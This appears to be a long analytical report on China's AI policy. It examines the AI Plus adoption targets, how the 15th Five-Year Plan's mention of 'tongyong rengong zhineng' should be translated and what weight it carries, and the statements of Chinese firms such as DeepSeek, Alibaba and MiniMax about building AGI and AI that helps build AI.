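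Still, ministries soon turned this signal into measurable tasks. Sector plans for energy and education followed, and in January 2026 eight government departments published one for manufacturing. By 2027 they want three to five general-purpose models in use across industry, along with 100 industrial datasets and 500 model use cases, according to The News International's *China plans secure core AI technologies and industrial dominance by 2027*. They also intend to select 1,000 benchmark companies, according to *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

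An industry ministry circular of August 2026 is much closer to an order than the 70% target is. It requires every region to survey its AI service providers, the firms that help other companies install AI, and sets a target of 3,000 of them in a national pool by the end of 2027, according to Global Times' *China launches special action to cultivate AI application service providers*.

Results are harder to judge. Li said in March that more than 30% of larger manufacturers were using AI by the end of 2025. In December, at a conference on AI Plus, another official from his ministry again put the figure at over 30%, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Both figures are minimums, so adoption may have risen, but the public numbers don't show an increase, even though raising adoption was the goal that year. They also include any firm that uses AI,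 regardless of how it uses it. Arcesati suggests that output per worker in each industry would be a more informative measure than the number of robots installed.

### Stated aims and inferred ones

The same six aims recur across the texts, and officials describe each one more narrowly than outsiders often assume.

| Aim | What the texts state | What readers infer |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | AI is an engine of growth and should raise productivity | Leaders are counting on AI to rescue a weak economy |
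| Ageing | AI should help with elder care and with jobs that lack workers | Robots are meant to replace a shrinking workforce |
| Industrial upgrading | Traditional industries should adopt AI, and new ones should grow | Beijing wants to keep its old industries as well as lead in new ones |
| Self-reliance | China should master high-end chips and basic software | American export controls are the reason |
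| Social control | AI should serve public security and social stability | The Party wants to predict protests and protect its rule |
| National power | China should gain the initiative, and "superiority", in AI | The aim is to beat the United States, perhaps to AGI |

Some of these inferences are safer than others. The inference about the workforce is plausible, and VandeHei uses it to explain China's interest in robots, but he also reports youth unemployment of 19%, which gives the government reason to be careful about automation. The State Council accordingly told officials to use AI agents where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and to steer innovation towards fields that create jobs.

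Xi was calling for critical technologies to be under Chinese control four years before Washington imposed its export controls of October 2022, so the controls cannot be the whole reason for self-reliance either. They made an existing aim more urgent. China has also found this aim hard to meet in full. The United States Studies Centre judges that Made in China 2025, an industrial plan launched in 2015, largely succeeded in reducing dependence on foreign technology but had mixed results in integrated circuits.

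The plans are surprisingly direct about social control. The 2017 plan discusses sensing the public's psychological changes, and the AI Plus text calls for using AI in public security early warning and in identifying online information. Neither states the purpose of protecting Party rule, though it is easy to infer in a one-party state. When Xi called for AI to be "controllable" at both study sessions, he meant control over the technology itself, not social control.

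The last row matters most for whether China is racing, but it also rests on the weakest inference. Neither the two readouts nor the AI Plus text names the United States. Chinese leaders plainly have the United States in mind when they speak of international competition, but they can want to lead in AI without racing to AGI.

### Does Beijing put application first?

Many Western accounts sum this up by saying that America is chasing superintelligence while China puts AI to work. Good evidence supports the claim about China. The phrase about applications is in the headline of the April 2025 readout, and AI Plus is entirely a programme for adoption. The emphasis has lasted, with a State Council meeting on 16 October 2026 calling for using practical applications to drive technological innovation and for deepening AI Plus, Global Times reported. Arcesati expected adoption and self-reliance to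 be the two main AI themes of the Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030. She also found a belief in Beijing that AI can fix almost any domestic problem, from ageing to climate change, and doubted that the returns would justify that belief.

The texts don't rank research below applications, though the phrase "application first" suggests they do. "Technology-Led" is the first principle of the 2017 plan, even though Hine and Floridi, using word counts, found more in it about applications than about basic research. In 2025 Xi said that winning in AI requires breakthroughs in basic theory. The aims in the AI Plus text include new model architectures and very large computing clusters. At the December 2026 conference, an event devoted to applications, the industry ministry said it would also concentrate on high-performance chips and fundamental algorithms. It promised to encourage work on brain-inspired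 AI and on world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай* (2026).

Beijing justifies AI by its uses and treats research and chips as necessary for those uses. Under the October 2026 formula, applications are also a source of new technology, since companies learn from customers and collect data from them. Some analysts conclude that frontier research and diffusion form one strategy, which bears directly on whether AGI is a state goal.

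Plans may also understate frontier work because companies do it. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes a state that supplies electricity, data centres, a protected market for domestic chips and trained engineers, then leaves firms to compete. Yu sums up this approach with an official slogan: the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. Ministries have little need to write plans for building the best model, because companies are already trying to, but they do need plans for getting AI into a provincial hospital or a small parts factory, where nobody will do it unprompted. We would therefore expect many official documents about adoption whether or not the leadership also cared a great deal about the frontier. The power, chips and engineers that the state provides for ordinary uses are also the ones a company would need to pursue AGI.

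## Has the Chinese state made artificial general intelligence a goal?

In March 2026, a phrase that many translators render as "artificial general intelligence" appeared in a Chinese five-year plan for the first time. Readers immediately disagreed about its significance. In *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* (2026), a thread on the internet forum LessWrong, the first poster took it as an announcement that China would build AGI. Another replied that the phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and probably meant general-purpose AI. The counterargument was that the 2017 text was not a five-year plan, and that the promotion of provincial leaders usually depends on the goals in a five-year plan. Specialists who read Chinese have similar disagreements about what the phrase means and how much of a commitment it represents in an official text.

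### What the phrase means

The Chinese phrase for artificial general intelligence is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence". *Tongyong* means general, universal or suitable for common use, and implies no comparison with human beings. Chinese officials apply it to many things. The *15th Five Year Plan Draft* (2026) uses it for basic electronic components, for computers carried on satellites, and for the kind of quantum computer that English speakers call "universal".

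Heide writes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that translators render the Chinese term as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on the context. The writer Johanna Costigan prefers "general-purpose" in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments. She takes "general" to describe a tool's range of uses, whereas American definitions of AGI usually stress human-like intelligence. A chatbot that translates, writes code and drafts letters is already general-purpose AI, but AGI requires much more.

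The English term is less clear than this contrast suggests. One of the LessWrong posters pointed out that the words "artificial general intelligence" don't imply being better than humans at everything. English speakers hear that meaning because American companies and researchers have used the term that way for years. Many Chinese scientists and founders use *tongyong rengong zhineng* in the same ambitious sense. A translator therefore has to consider who is writing and which other terms appear in the text.

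### From a research topic to the Politburo

The State Council's 2017 plan lists "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" among many research topics for theorists, but none of the plan's goals for 2020, 2025 or 2030 mentions it. The translation is from Johnson (2025), *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, the source of the Jamestown Foundation's position.

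The phrase "general artificial intelligence" reached the top leadership in late April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. The Politburo was holding an ordinary meeting, not a study session on AI, and only one sentence of the readout dealt with AI. Leaders said that officials should attach importance to developing general artificial intelligence, create an environment for innovation and guard against risks. Heide notes that no Politburo readout had promoted such systems before. Because Politburo readouts rank so highly, the sentence is strong evidence that the leaders had agreed on something, but it is less clear what they had agreed on.

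A couple of months later, *People's Daily* printed an opinion article that cited the meeting and explained the term. According to ChinaTalk, the article contrasted specialised AI with general-purpose AI, which can do many tasks, and described the latter as still in its early stages. It was an ordinary signed piece, so the sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate gives it too much authority by treating it as the Party clarifying its own words.

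*Economic Daily*, a state newspaper whose job is to communicate the Party's economic policies, explained the same sentence differently. It quoted the Politburo and defined the term as "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Autonomy and creativity go well beyond doing several tasks, although this definition doesn't mention human-level ability either. In February 2025 Gao Wen, the professor who had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, wrote in *People's Daily* that AI was moving from "weak" to "strong". Strong AI is an older name for something close to AGI. His article should be treated with the same caution as the one the sceptic relies on.

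The timing suggests that the leaders mainly had ChatGPT in mind. They had earlier been interested in specific uses of AI, and they now needed a name for systems that were not built for one job. Heide reads the change as a turn towards the methods of OpenAI and DeepMind. Both companies were openly trying to build AGI, but leaders who wanted to follow their methods may or may not have shared that goal.

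### Local programmes

Beijing's city government responded within weeks. In May 2023 it issued measures to promote "general artificial intelligence" and a partnership plan for the industry. Both mostly address the everyday needs of teams that train large models. In one of the documents, officials described the need for compute as "urgent". The city would bring together Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre to provide subsidised computing, and draw on capacity in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. It would also start a data partnership with nine founding members and support research on reasoning, agents and aligning models with human intentions.

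In a more ambitious passage, city officials called for "exploring new paths toward AGI", in Johnson's translation, through embodied AI (AI that acts in the physical world) and brain-inspired systems. Chatbots, which the rest of the document already supported, would probably not have needed new paths, so by 2023 at least one Chinese city government was using the phrase for something that did not yet exist.

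Beijing had also been funding such research since before ChatGPT. In 2020 the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened with support from the city and from the national ministries of science and education. Its task is basic research on agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans, which is close to what Americans mean by AGI. Johnson lists several other programmes:

| Date | Place or institution | Programme | Content |
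|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Anhui | Three-year action plan for general AI | A national contest in applying general AI, with over 300 teams and subsidies for winning projects that settled in the province |
| December 2023 | Inner Mongolia | Contest in applying general AI | Over 120 companies, and a new centre for combining general AI with industry |
| 2024 | Chinese Academy of Sciences | AGI software centre | How large models work, software for parallel computing, uses in science |
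| April 2025 | Shanghai | Call for AGI projects | Embodied, scientific, spatial, swarm and brain-inspired intelligence |

The phrase clearly means different things in different rows. Human-level AI doesn't exist yet, so nobody can hold a contest in applying it, and officials in Anhui and Inner Mongolia must have been thinking of existing large models. Inner Mongolia also has spare data-centre capacity to use. Shanghai's list, by contrast, looks like a real research agenda for going beyond existing models. ChinaTalk's sceptic adds that even the more ambitious local plans focus on healthcare, government services, city management and self-driving cars.

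The spread of these programmes also does not prove that the central government wanted AGI. After April 2023, provinces competing for AI investment could quote a Politburo sentence to support whatever they were already doing. Scientists were also pushing for AGI. According to *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (Qian, 2026), state-backed laboratories have interpreted the AI Plus programme creatively to justify research aimed at AGI.

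### The sentence in the 15th Five-Year Plan

A five-year plan covers all economic and social policy, and ministries and provinces use it to set budgets and priorities. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, mentions AGI in a chapter on the supply of compute, algorithms and data, under a heading about improving models. The plan encourages innovation in multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence. In the translation that Qian uses, the same sentence ends with a call to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". In the next sentence, the plan calls for general-purpose large models (*tongyong da moxing*) to develop in parallel with models for particular industries.

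Qian argues that the two sentences together rule out the old translation. In 2017 a reader could safely take *tongyong rengong zhineng* to mean general-purpose AI, but the drafters of 2026 had another term for general-purpose models and listed them separately. Her argument shows that the drafters meant something other than the large models that Chinese companies already sell, but not that they meant AI that equals people at most cognitive tasks. They could have had in mind a more flexible kind of general-purpose AI that combines the technologies they had just named. Costigan read the same passage and kept her translation. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, translates the term as AGI but warns that the Chinese lacks some of the English connotations.

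The earlier Beijing measures help somewhat in interpreting the term. In 2023 city officials wrote of exploring "new paths" (*xin lujing*) to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and in 2026 national planners wrote of exploring "development paths" (*fazhan lujing*) to it. The resemblance may be a coincidence, but if the planners borrowed the city's wording, it pointed beyond today's language models. A general system that nobody has built and that requires new paths to reach is close to a description of AGI, however the term is translated.

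The five-year plan mentions AGI in less than half a sentence of its roughly 140 pages. Qian observes that the plan's executive summary leaves it out. The 2026 Government Work Report, in which Premier Li Qiang set out the year's tasks, does not mention it either. Costigan infers that Beijing sees AGI as a long-term pursuit, worth including in the five-year plan but not pressing enough for the one-year plan.

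The *15th Five Year Plan* uses its most forceful language for other technologies. In Euclera's English translation, it calls for "unconventional measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" in chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The list is open-ended, but it does not name AI. AI appears in the next section, on strategic frontiers, where a box lists research tasks. The AI tasks include high-performance chips, new model architectures, algorithms whose decisions people can interpret, and safety technology, but again not AGI.

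The planners' wording on AGI is also cautious. They want officials to "accelerate breakthroughs" in the basic theory and core technologies of AI, but for AGI the verb is "explore" (*tansuo*), which they also use for regulatory sandboxes and for trying out spring and autumn school holidays. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* offers two explanations for the caution: Beijing may doubt that scaling up current models is the only route to more general AI, or it may not want to tie national strategy to a contested concept. "Explore" gives officials permission to try something without making them answerable for the result. In Ang's terms, this is a grey directive, which invites experiments. A laboratory director can now quote the five-year plan when applying for money for AGI research.

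The AGI clause has no date, budget, measure of success or responsible agency, although the same planners set precise targets for other technologies. By 2030, China is to have 500,000 base stations for the next version of 5G and about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power in operation. When the head of the National Development and Reform Commission presented the plan's AI targets in March, the number he cited was a projection that AI-related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030. The State Council had set the same figure in 2017.

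Elsewhere in the plan, the box on frontier research includes an entry on brain science, alongside entries on nuclear fusion and lunar exploration. The brain science entry is mostly about treating disease, but it ends by calling on researchers to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". On wording alone, this commits the state to more than the AGI clause does. The plan doesn't specify what the system has to be able to do, though, and researchers could satisfy the instruction with a modest experimental platform. In December 2026 the industry ministry promised to encourage brain-inspired AI, which suggests that officials still care about the subject but doesn't show how much they will spend on it.

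AI as a whole gets far more attention in the plan than AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, counted 52 mentions of AI, against six in the previous plan of 2021. AI Safety in China counted only 30, presumably by a different rule. Most of the mentions concern putting AI to use, and the phrase about seizing the "commanding heights" of AI refers to its industrial applications. AI Safety in China also finds that the previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, so AGI entered the five-year plans just as their emphasis was moving towards deployment. This may be why a Caixin Global commentary, *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), called the tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had produced seven of the world's 28 strongest language models.

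### Johnson's case that AGI is central

Five months before the plan appeared, Johnson had argued that AGI was already a top priority for the Party. He describes a single strategy that combines deployment with frontier research. Under what the Party calls the "new national system", the state builds computing centres, funds research and competitions, and sets standards, while companies turn breakthroughs into products. Deployment brings in revenue and gives the Party political legitimacy. Frontier research frees China from foreign technology and keeps AGI within reach. Because deployment and research support each other, a document's focus on factories and hospitals does not imply indifference to AGI.

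This argument is serious because it explains how a government could pursue AGI for years while seldom naming it. It also fits China's approach to other technologies, in which the state spread its support across an entire industry. The 2026 plan then gave Johnson some support by naming AGI in a top-level national document. He had also expected more prescriptive targets for compute, model capability and agents. On capability, the plan called for an evaluation system but set no level for models to reach.

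The argument depends, however, on a series of inferences from texts that mostly do not mention AGI, and several of them fail.

In its 2017 plan, the State Council asked for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". Johnson takes this to establish "generalizable intelligence" as a research goal. But in machine learning, to generalise means to perform well on data that the system did not see in training, and even a spam filter has to do that. The 2017 research topic on general AI would have been better evidence. Johnson quotes it, but he later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term.

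Johnson argues that Xi's call in 2018 to enter the "no man's land" of AI research "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". He reads Xi's remarks at the April 2025 study session in a similar way, because he holds that the Party's phrase "new generation AI" has included generalisable intelligence since 2017. By that reasoning, no Chinese speech about AI could count as evidence against his view. The leaders also knew the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general AI) by 2025, since the Politburo had used it in 2023, yet the term does not appear in the 2025 readout. Johnson does not discuss the 2023 readout, which is the best evidence that interest in general AI had reached the top leadership.

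The most important step in Johnson's argument is treating "general large models" as AGI. In June 2025 the industry ministry held a meeting on AI in manufacturing and told officials to coordinate the development of general large models and industry-specific ones. Johnson concludes that AGI had entered "the operating system of national industrial strategy". But the ministry was distinguishing models that any industry can use from models built for one industry, such as steelmaking, and Chinese companies were already selling both. The five-year plan makes the same distinction in the sentence after the one on AGI. That passage weakens the sceptics' translation, but it also weakens Johnson's argument, because if AGI and general large models are different things, instructions about the models are not instructions to build AGI.

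The AI Plus targets for smart devices and agents raise a similar problem. Johnson infers from them that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". But simple agents, such as ones that fill in expense claims, would presumably count towards the targets, so China could meet them without AGI. He could have argued more modestly that diffusion would help China towards AGI even if AGI is not its purpose. Many researchers think that better agents are a step towards AGI, and widespread use gives companies the money and experience to improve them.

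Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Johnson also cites this as a sign that the "Party-state" now considers general intelligence attainable and necessary. But Wu was speaking for his company, and Johnson does not show that officials had adopted his view.

The evidence supports Johnson's account of the two halves better than his claim about AGI. The 2026 drafters want companies to improve their models by using them in valuable applications, so they see deployment and model development as connected. National ministries have also backed research on AGI in the full sense of the term since 2020, as the institute in Beijing shows. The Chinese state therefore supports AGI, among other things. Calling AGI central would require evidence that officials choose it over something else, such as cheaper robots or wider use of existing models,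 when they cannot have both.

### The sceptics' case after the 2026 plan

In ChinaTalk's early 2025 debate, the sceptic first argues that China's leaders have not backed AGI when they had the opportunity. In the weeks after DeepSeek's breakthrough, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang, reportedly to discuss that year's Government Work Report. Although Liang's stated goal is AGI, Li used the report to promise wide use of large models, along with AI phones and computers, and to continue the AI Plus programme. Xi also met Liang, at a gathering where hardware makers such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD got the best seats.

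The bureaucracy seemed no more enthusiastic about AGI. When the industry ministry used the Politburo's phrase in a funding round, it grouped AGI with the metaverse and brain-computer interfaces and asked for only small computing projects. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, said that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". The believer in the debate dismissed this as diplomacy, reasonably, since Ding had good reason to reassure foreigners, but could not point to a central AGI project. Xi likes to invoke the campaign that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite, but ChinaTalk found no sign that he had organised a similar campaign for AGI, and no clear evidence that senior policymakers expect AGI soon.

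The 2026 plan weakens one part of this case. Sceptics have usually responded to official mentions of AGI by saying that the Chinese term might only mean general-purpose AI. That is harder to argue here because the plan lists general-purpose models separately. The 2023 article in *People's Daily* is not conclusive evidence of what planners meant three years later.

The rest of the case holds up well. The plan is mostly about deployment, and its AGI clause comes with no project or funding. *China's Next Technology Push*, from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, also concludes that Beijing is putting the spread of AI first. ChinaTalk wrote that it might change its view if the government or major investors began radically centralising resources while changing their public tone. The change in tone is limited to half a sentence, and the planners have asked officials only to study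 the case for building very large computing clusters.

The plan does leave room for state-backed work on AGI. It calls for an early start on major national science projects for 2035 without naming their subjects in that passage, and one of them could be AGI. It also proposes giving leading companies more freedom to choose technical routes in state-funded projects, a change that Ben Murphy of CSET discusses in the DigiChina collection. A company that believed in AGI could then pursue it partly with public money, even if no official had decided that China should.

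Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", and the texts support that description better than either side of ChinaTalk's debate. AGI has been an official research direction since 2026, but nothing in the plan suggests that leaders expect it within a few years or want to reorganise policy around it. The clause also mentions no rival and no urgency, and a race in the strict sense requires both. Qian warns against using the term "AGI" to measure Chinese determination at all. Chinese laboratories have commercial reasons to automate coding and research whether or not they believe in AGI, and they can do so without the term appearing in a policy document.

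## What do Chinese AI companies and scientists say they are building?

Chinese founders and scientists discuss AGI far more freely than the five-year plan does, and several say outright that they are building it. But they mean different things by the term, and most were speaking to people whose money, labour or approval they wanted.

### Companies that name AGI as a goal

In 2026, while raising outside money for the first time, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng told prospective investors that AGI was a primary goal and that he would not chase quick revenue, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances*. In July a supposed transcript of one of his investor meetings began circulating online, and The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026) gives parts of it in English. Liang has not confirmed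 the transcript, and *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that Bloomberg had not verified it. But Bloomberg's sources said Liang suspended a second funding round partly because he was frustrated by online reports of his comments. So he probably said something similar, though individual sentences may be wrong.

In the transcript, Liang says the main unsolved problem is continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after its developers have finished training it. He says nobody has found a method that works, and that general intelligence will follow easily once somebody does. He also sees no limit yet to what larger language models can do.

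Other companies set out their aims in January 2026 at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit for AI researchers and founders that Zhipu (Z.ai) held with Tsinghua University. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is an abridged translation of the discussion. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, called AGI a long-term undertaking and hoped that new model designs and continual learning would make machines "just a little bit stronger than humans". Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, quoted a conversation with his company's chatbot, Kimi, in saying that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, described AGI more modestly as an agent that can solve a rare problem after the user has searched everywhere and found no help.

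In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), told the company's annual cloud-computing conference in Hangzhou that AGI should free people from 80% of routine work and that superintelligence would then produce "super scientists" and "super engineers", according to Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025). KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025) sets out the three stages he described. AI first learns to reason from human knowledge. It then uses tools to assist people, which is roughly where the industry stood at the time. Finally, it learns on its own from the physical world and surpasses people. In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, the blogger afraw (2025) wrote that this was the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. Alibaba still considered the last stage distant,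 however, and a version of the three stages that Zhang (2025) published that November said it "remains far in the future".

Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI, said in June 2026 that his personal goal was to establish a long-term AGI organisation in China, NDTV reported. He was speaking at a Tencent event co-hosted by local authorities and attended by senior Beijing officials. He also suggested that China's advantage might lie in smaller, cheaper models that handle everyday tasks reliably. MiniMax's Yan Junjie has said that AGI must handle several kinds of input, such as images and sound, although Qian notes that other Chinese companies regard his firm as purely commercial.

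### People who put use first

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says the United States is pursuing AGI, which he associates with philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence, while China uses AI to solve practical development problems. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thinks making AI available to everyone matters more than chasing a grand narrative about AGI. Qian cites both men. Fortune (2025) reports that Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma similarly told staff in April 2025 that the company was not trying to make machines more like humans. Five months later, Alibaba's chief executive was promoting superintelligence.

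These are mostly views about priorities. Ren and Gong don't say that AGI is impossible, and a country could follow their advice while some of its laboratories pursued AGI. Baidu's Robin Li, by contrast, said that nobody yet knows how to reach it. But *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) records that a national laboratory led by Baidu had announced in 2017 that it would build a research platform for "general AI".

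### The route through the physical world

Leading American laboratories mostly expect to reach AGI through software, with models that learn to write code and do research, then help build their successors. Many Chinese scientists describe a longer route, which Qian has reconstructed from speeches, interviews and papers.

One proposed path to AGI starts with a multimodal model, because language alone gives a system only second-hand information about its surroundings. Developers then add a world model, which lets the system simulate the effects of its actions. An ordinary reasoning model works through a problem in words, whereas a system with a world model can simulate pushing a cup towards the edge of a table, predict that it would fall, and choose a different action. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-affiliated laboratory, predicted that in 2026 world models would emerge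 as the main path to AGI.

The system then gets a body, usually a robot. The aim is to collect data from the real world, which is more complicated than any simulation of it. Local governments have funded "boot camps" where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks, sometimes with people controlling them remotely.

Finally, the results go back into training. If the robot drops the cup, training adjusts the model in response to the failure, and the model tries again. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, calls this a closed loop. Wu argues that static data cannot close the loop, because a model trained on existing text is limited to what people have already expressed. A model that gathered its own experience could in principle get past that limit.

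Chinese AI scientists and companies differ on how important embodiment is. Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor who began studying embodied AI in the 1980s, puts interaction with the physical world last of three stages, after conversation with people and action in virtual worlds. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, considers embodiment crucial but expects large models to remain the foundation. Qian saw no clear interest in embodiment at DeepSeek. In The Low Down's transcript, Liang says embodiment may be DeepSeek's endpoint, but he was answering an investor who had more or less suggested it. Elsewhere in the meeting, he put coding agents first.

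Zheng Nanning, the professor who lectured the Politburo in April 2025, also thinks of AGI as machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world, although the readout of that session does not mention AGI.

Qian suspects that chip shortages have made the embodied route more appealing. If AGI depends mostly on compute, China is at a serious disadvantage, but if it depends on robots and factories, China may be ahead. The shortage can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang Bo started his work decades before Washington restricted chip sales. A more serious problem is that the route may not save much compute. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of China's main AI conference, held in Shanghai that July, Graylin found that Chinese robotics firms have a real advantage in hardware but are held back by software and training,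 the part of their work most exposed to chip restrictions. He put the 2025 volume of Unitree, a leading robot maker, at only 5,000 to 10,000 full humanoids, which gives developers few machines to learn from.

### What CSET found in Chinese research

In a 2022 CSET study, Hannas and colleagues looked for evidence of these ambitions in Chinese research. They profiled about 30 organisations in three fields: mainstream machine learning; brain-inspired AI, which copies structures or processes found in brains; and brain-computer interfaces, which might combine human and machine abilities. The study shows that leading Chinese institutions work in all three fields. But because the researchers chose organisations for their standing, achievements, publications and declared intentions, it cannot show how much of Chinese AI research aims at general AI.

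Their definition of "general AI" is also less demanding than most definitions of AGI. It covers software that can handle new situations more independently, whether or not it resembles or matches human intelligence. Still, one entry shows that Chinese companies were talking about AGI before ChatGPT appeared. In June 2021, Alibaba's research academy announced a model that it aimed to make the world's leading AGI model.

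*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on scientists who doubt that language models alone can lead to general AI. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compares China's achievements with these models to climbing Mount Everest when the real goal is to reach the moon. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is building a system from spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons send signals at particular moments, as real ones do. Tang Jie is less dismissive of language models. He thinks scaling still has a long way to go, but he also wants models to be embodied.

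To see whether research matched these statements, the team searched CSET's database for papers since 2021, mainly by Chinese authors, that mentioned both general AI and large language models. They found about 35, and a web search added 43. The lead analyst rejected 15 of the 78 as off topic. A subject expert reviewed the other 63 and chose 24 as examples of work on the models' weaknesses, such as poor reasoning, hallucination and a lack of contact with the physical world. The team concluded that major parts of China's AI community question whether language models can reach general AI and are considering or pursuing alternatives, with state backing.

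The sample supports a weaker conclusion. Several of the 24 papers are about getting more out of language models, including one on more efficient fine-tuning and a survey of how models learn from examples in a prompt. Researchers who had no intention of abandoning language models could have written these papers. Zhu co-wrote six of the 24, so the sample draws heavily on his own research. The team did not count how many Chinese papers accept language models as the way forward, or compare China's share of dissenters with America's. The critics also spoke before DeepSeek released R1, a model built for reasoning.

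But China's interest in the brain is long-standing. Hannas and Chang note that a national science plan issued in 2006 already listed brain science and cognition among its top research priorities. The alternatives are therefore more than a reaction to ChatGPT or export controls, though both have made them more urgent.

### AI that helps to build AI

Chinese companies are also working on the software route, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. In The Low Down's transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek's models should first be useful to DeepSeek itself, because that would help it build the next version faster. He calls this the fastest route to AGI, but says that AI cannot yet do the work without people. At AGI-Next, Tencent's Yao said that AI was already improving itself in limited settings. He gave the American example of Anthropic's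 Claude, which he said had written 95% of the code for its own project. He expected the change to be gradual.

In March 2026 MiniMax released M2.7, which it called its "first model deeply participating in its own evolution". The company said the model did 30% to 50% of the work in certain research and development settings, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026). In one project, an internal version spent more than 100 rounds improving a programming scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools and run code. In each round it studied failures, changed the code, ran tests and decided whether to keep the change. MiniMax reports a 30% gain in performance. It expects self-evolution to move gradually towards full autonomy, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*.

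These are the company's own figures, and the "certain" settings could be narrow. Improving a scaffold is a much smaller achievement than designing a better model, but it is the kind of research work engineers used to do by hand.

Qian warns that Western analysts can miss such work because they search for the wrong words. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds those records back into training. The institute said the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax said AI was writing 80% of its newly committed code. Qian thinks most technical readers would describe both efforts as attempts at recursive self-improvement. The institute wrote about "agentic capability" and the adoption targets of AI Plus, and MiniMax said it was approaching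 "infinite agent scaling", but neither used the term "recursive self-improvement" or its Chinese equivalent.

Chinese researchers have little reason to adopt Silicon Valley's vocabulary, so she does not accuse them of hiding anything. By March, MiniMax was advertising "self-evolution", which VentureBeat's *New MiniMax M2.7 proprietary AI model is self-evolving* translated as "recursive self-improvement". A keyword search for "recursive self-improvement" would have missed the company's own announcement.

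Qian's warning makes silence about AGI much weaker evidence of indifference. Automation still isn't evidence of racing, because a company that only wanted to cut its engineering costs would automate in much the same way. The numbers also need careful reading, because a company can automate 80% of its coding while people still make all the important research decisions, and 100 new designs matter little if none of them beats the existing ones.

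### How far to believe the speakers

Nearly all of these people had something to gain from what they said. Some also said things that are harder to explain as salesmanship.

| Speaker | What he or the company stood to gain | What salesmanship explains less well |
|---|---|---|
| Liang, to investors | Money for DeepSeek | He put in a large sum himself and admitted that the central problem was unsolved |
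| Tang, at AGI-Next | Confidence in Zhipu, which had just listed its shares | He said the gap with American models might be widening |
| Wu, at a cloud conference | Customers for Alibaba's data centres | Very little |
| Yao, at a Tencent event | Recruits and official goodwill | He talked up small, cheap models as well as AGI |
| MiniMax, at a product launch | Sales of M2.7 | It described a specific procedure, though nobody outside has audited the results |

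Wu's speech deserves the most skepticism because he was telling potential cloud customers that the future would require enormous amounts of computing, which his company sells. Zhipu also has a financial interest in talking about AGI, since it plans to fund its pursuit of AGI with the proceeds of a domestic share listing, according to Semafor. Its investors would expect to hear about AGI, so its founder would probably mention it whether or not he thought it was close.

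Liang's investment in DeepSeek is better evidence. He contributed 20 billion yuan to a round of just over 50 billion, according to Sinocism (2026), and had previously funded the company out of his own fortune. But the round also more than doubled his net worth, to $36 billion by Fan and Li's account. He also told investors that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could survive by selling access to its models.

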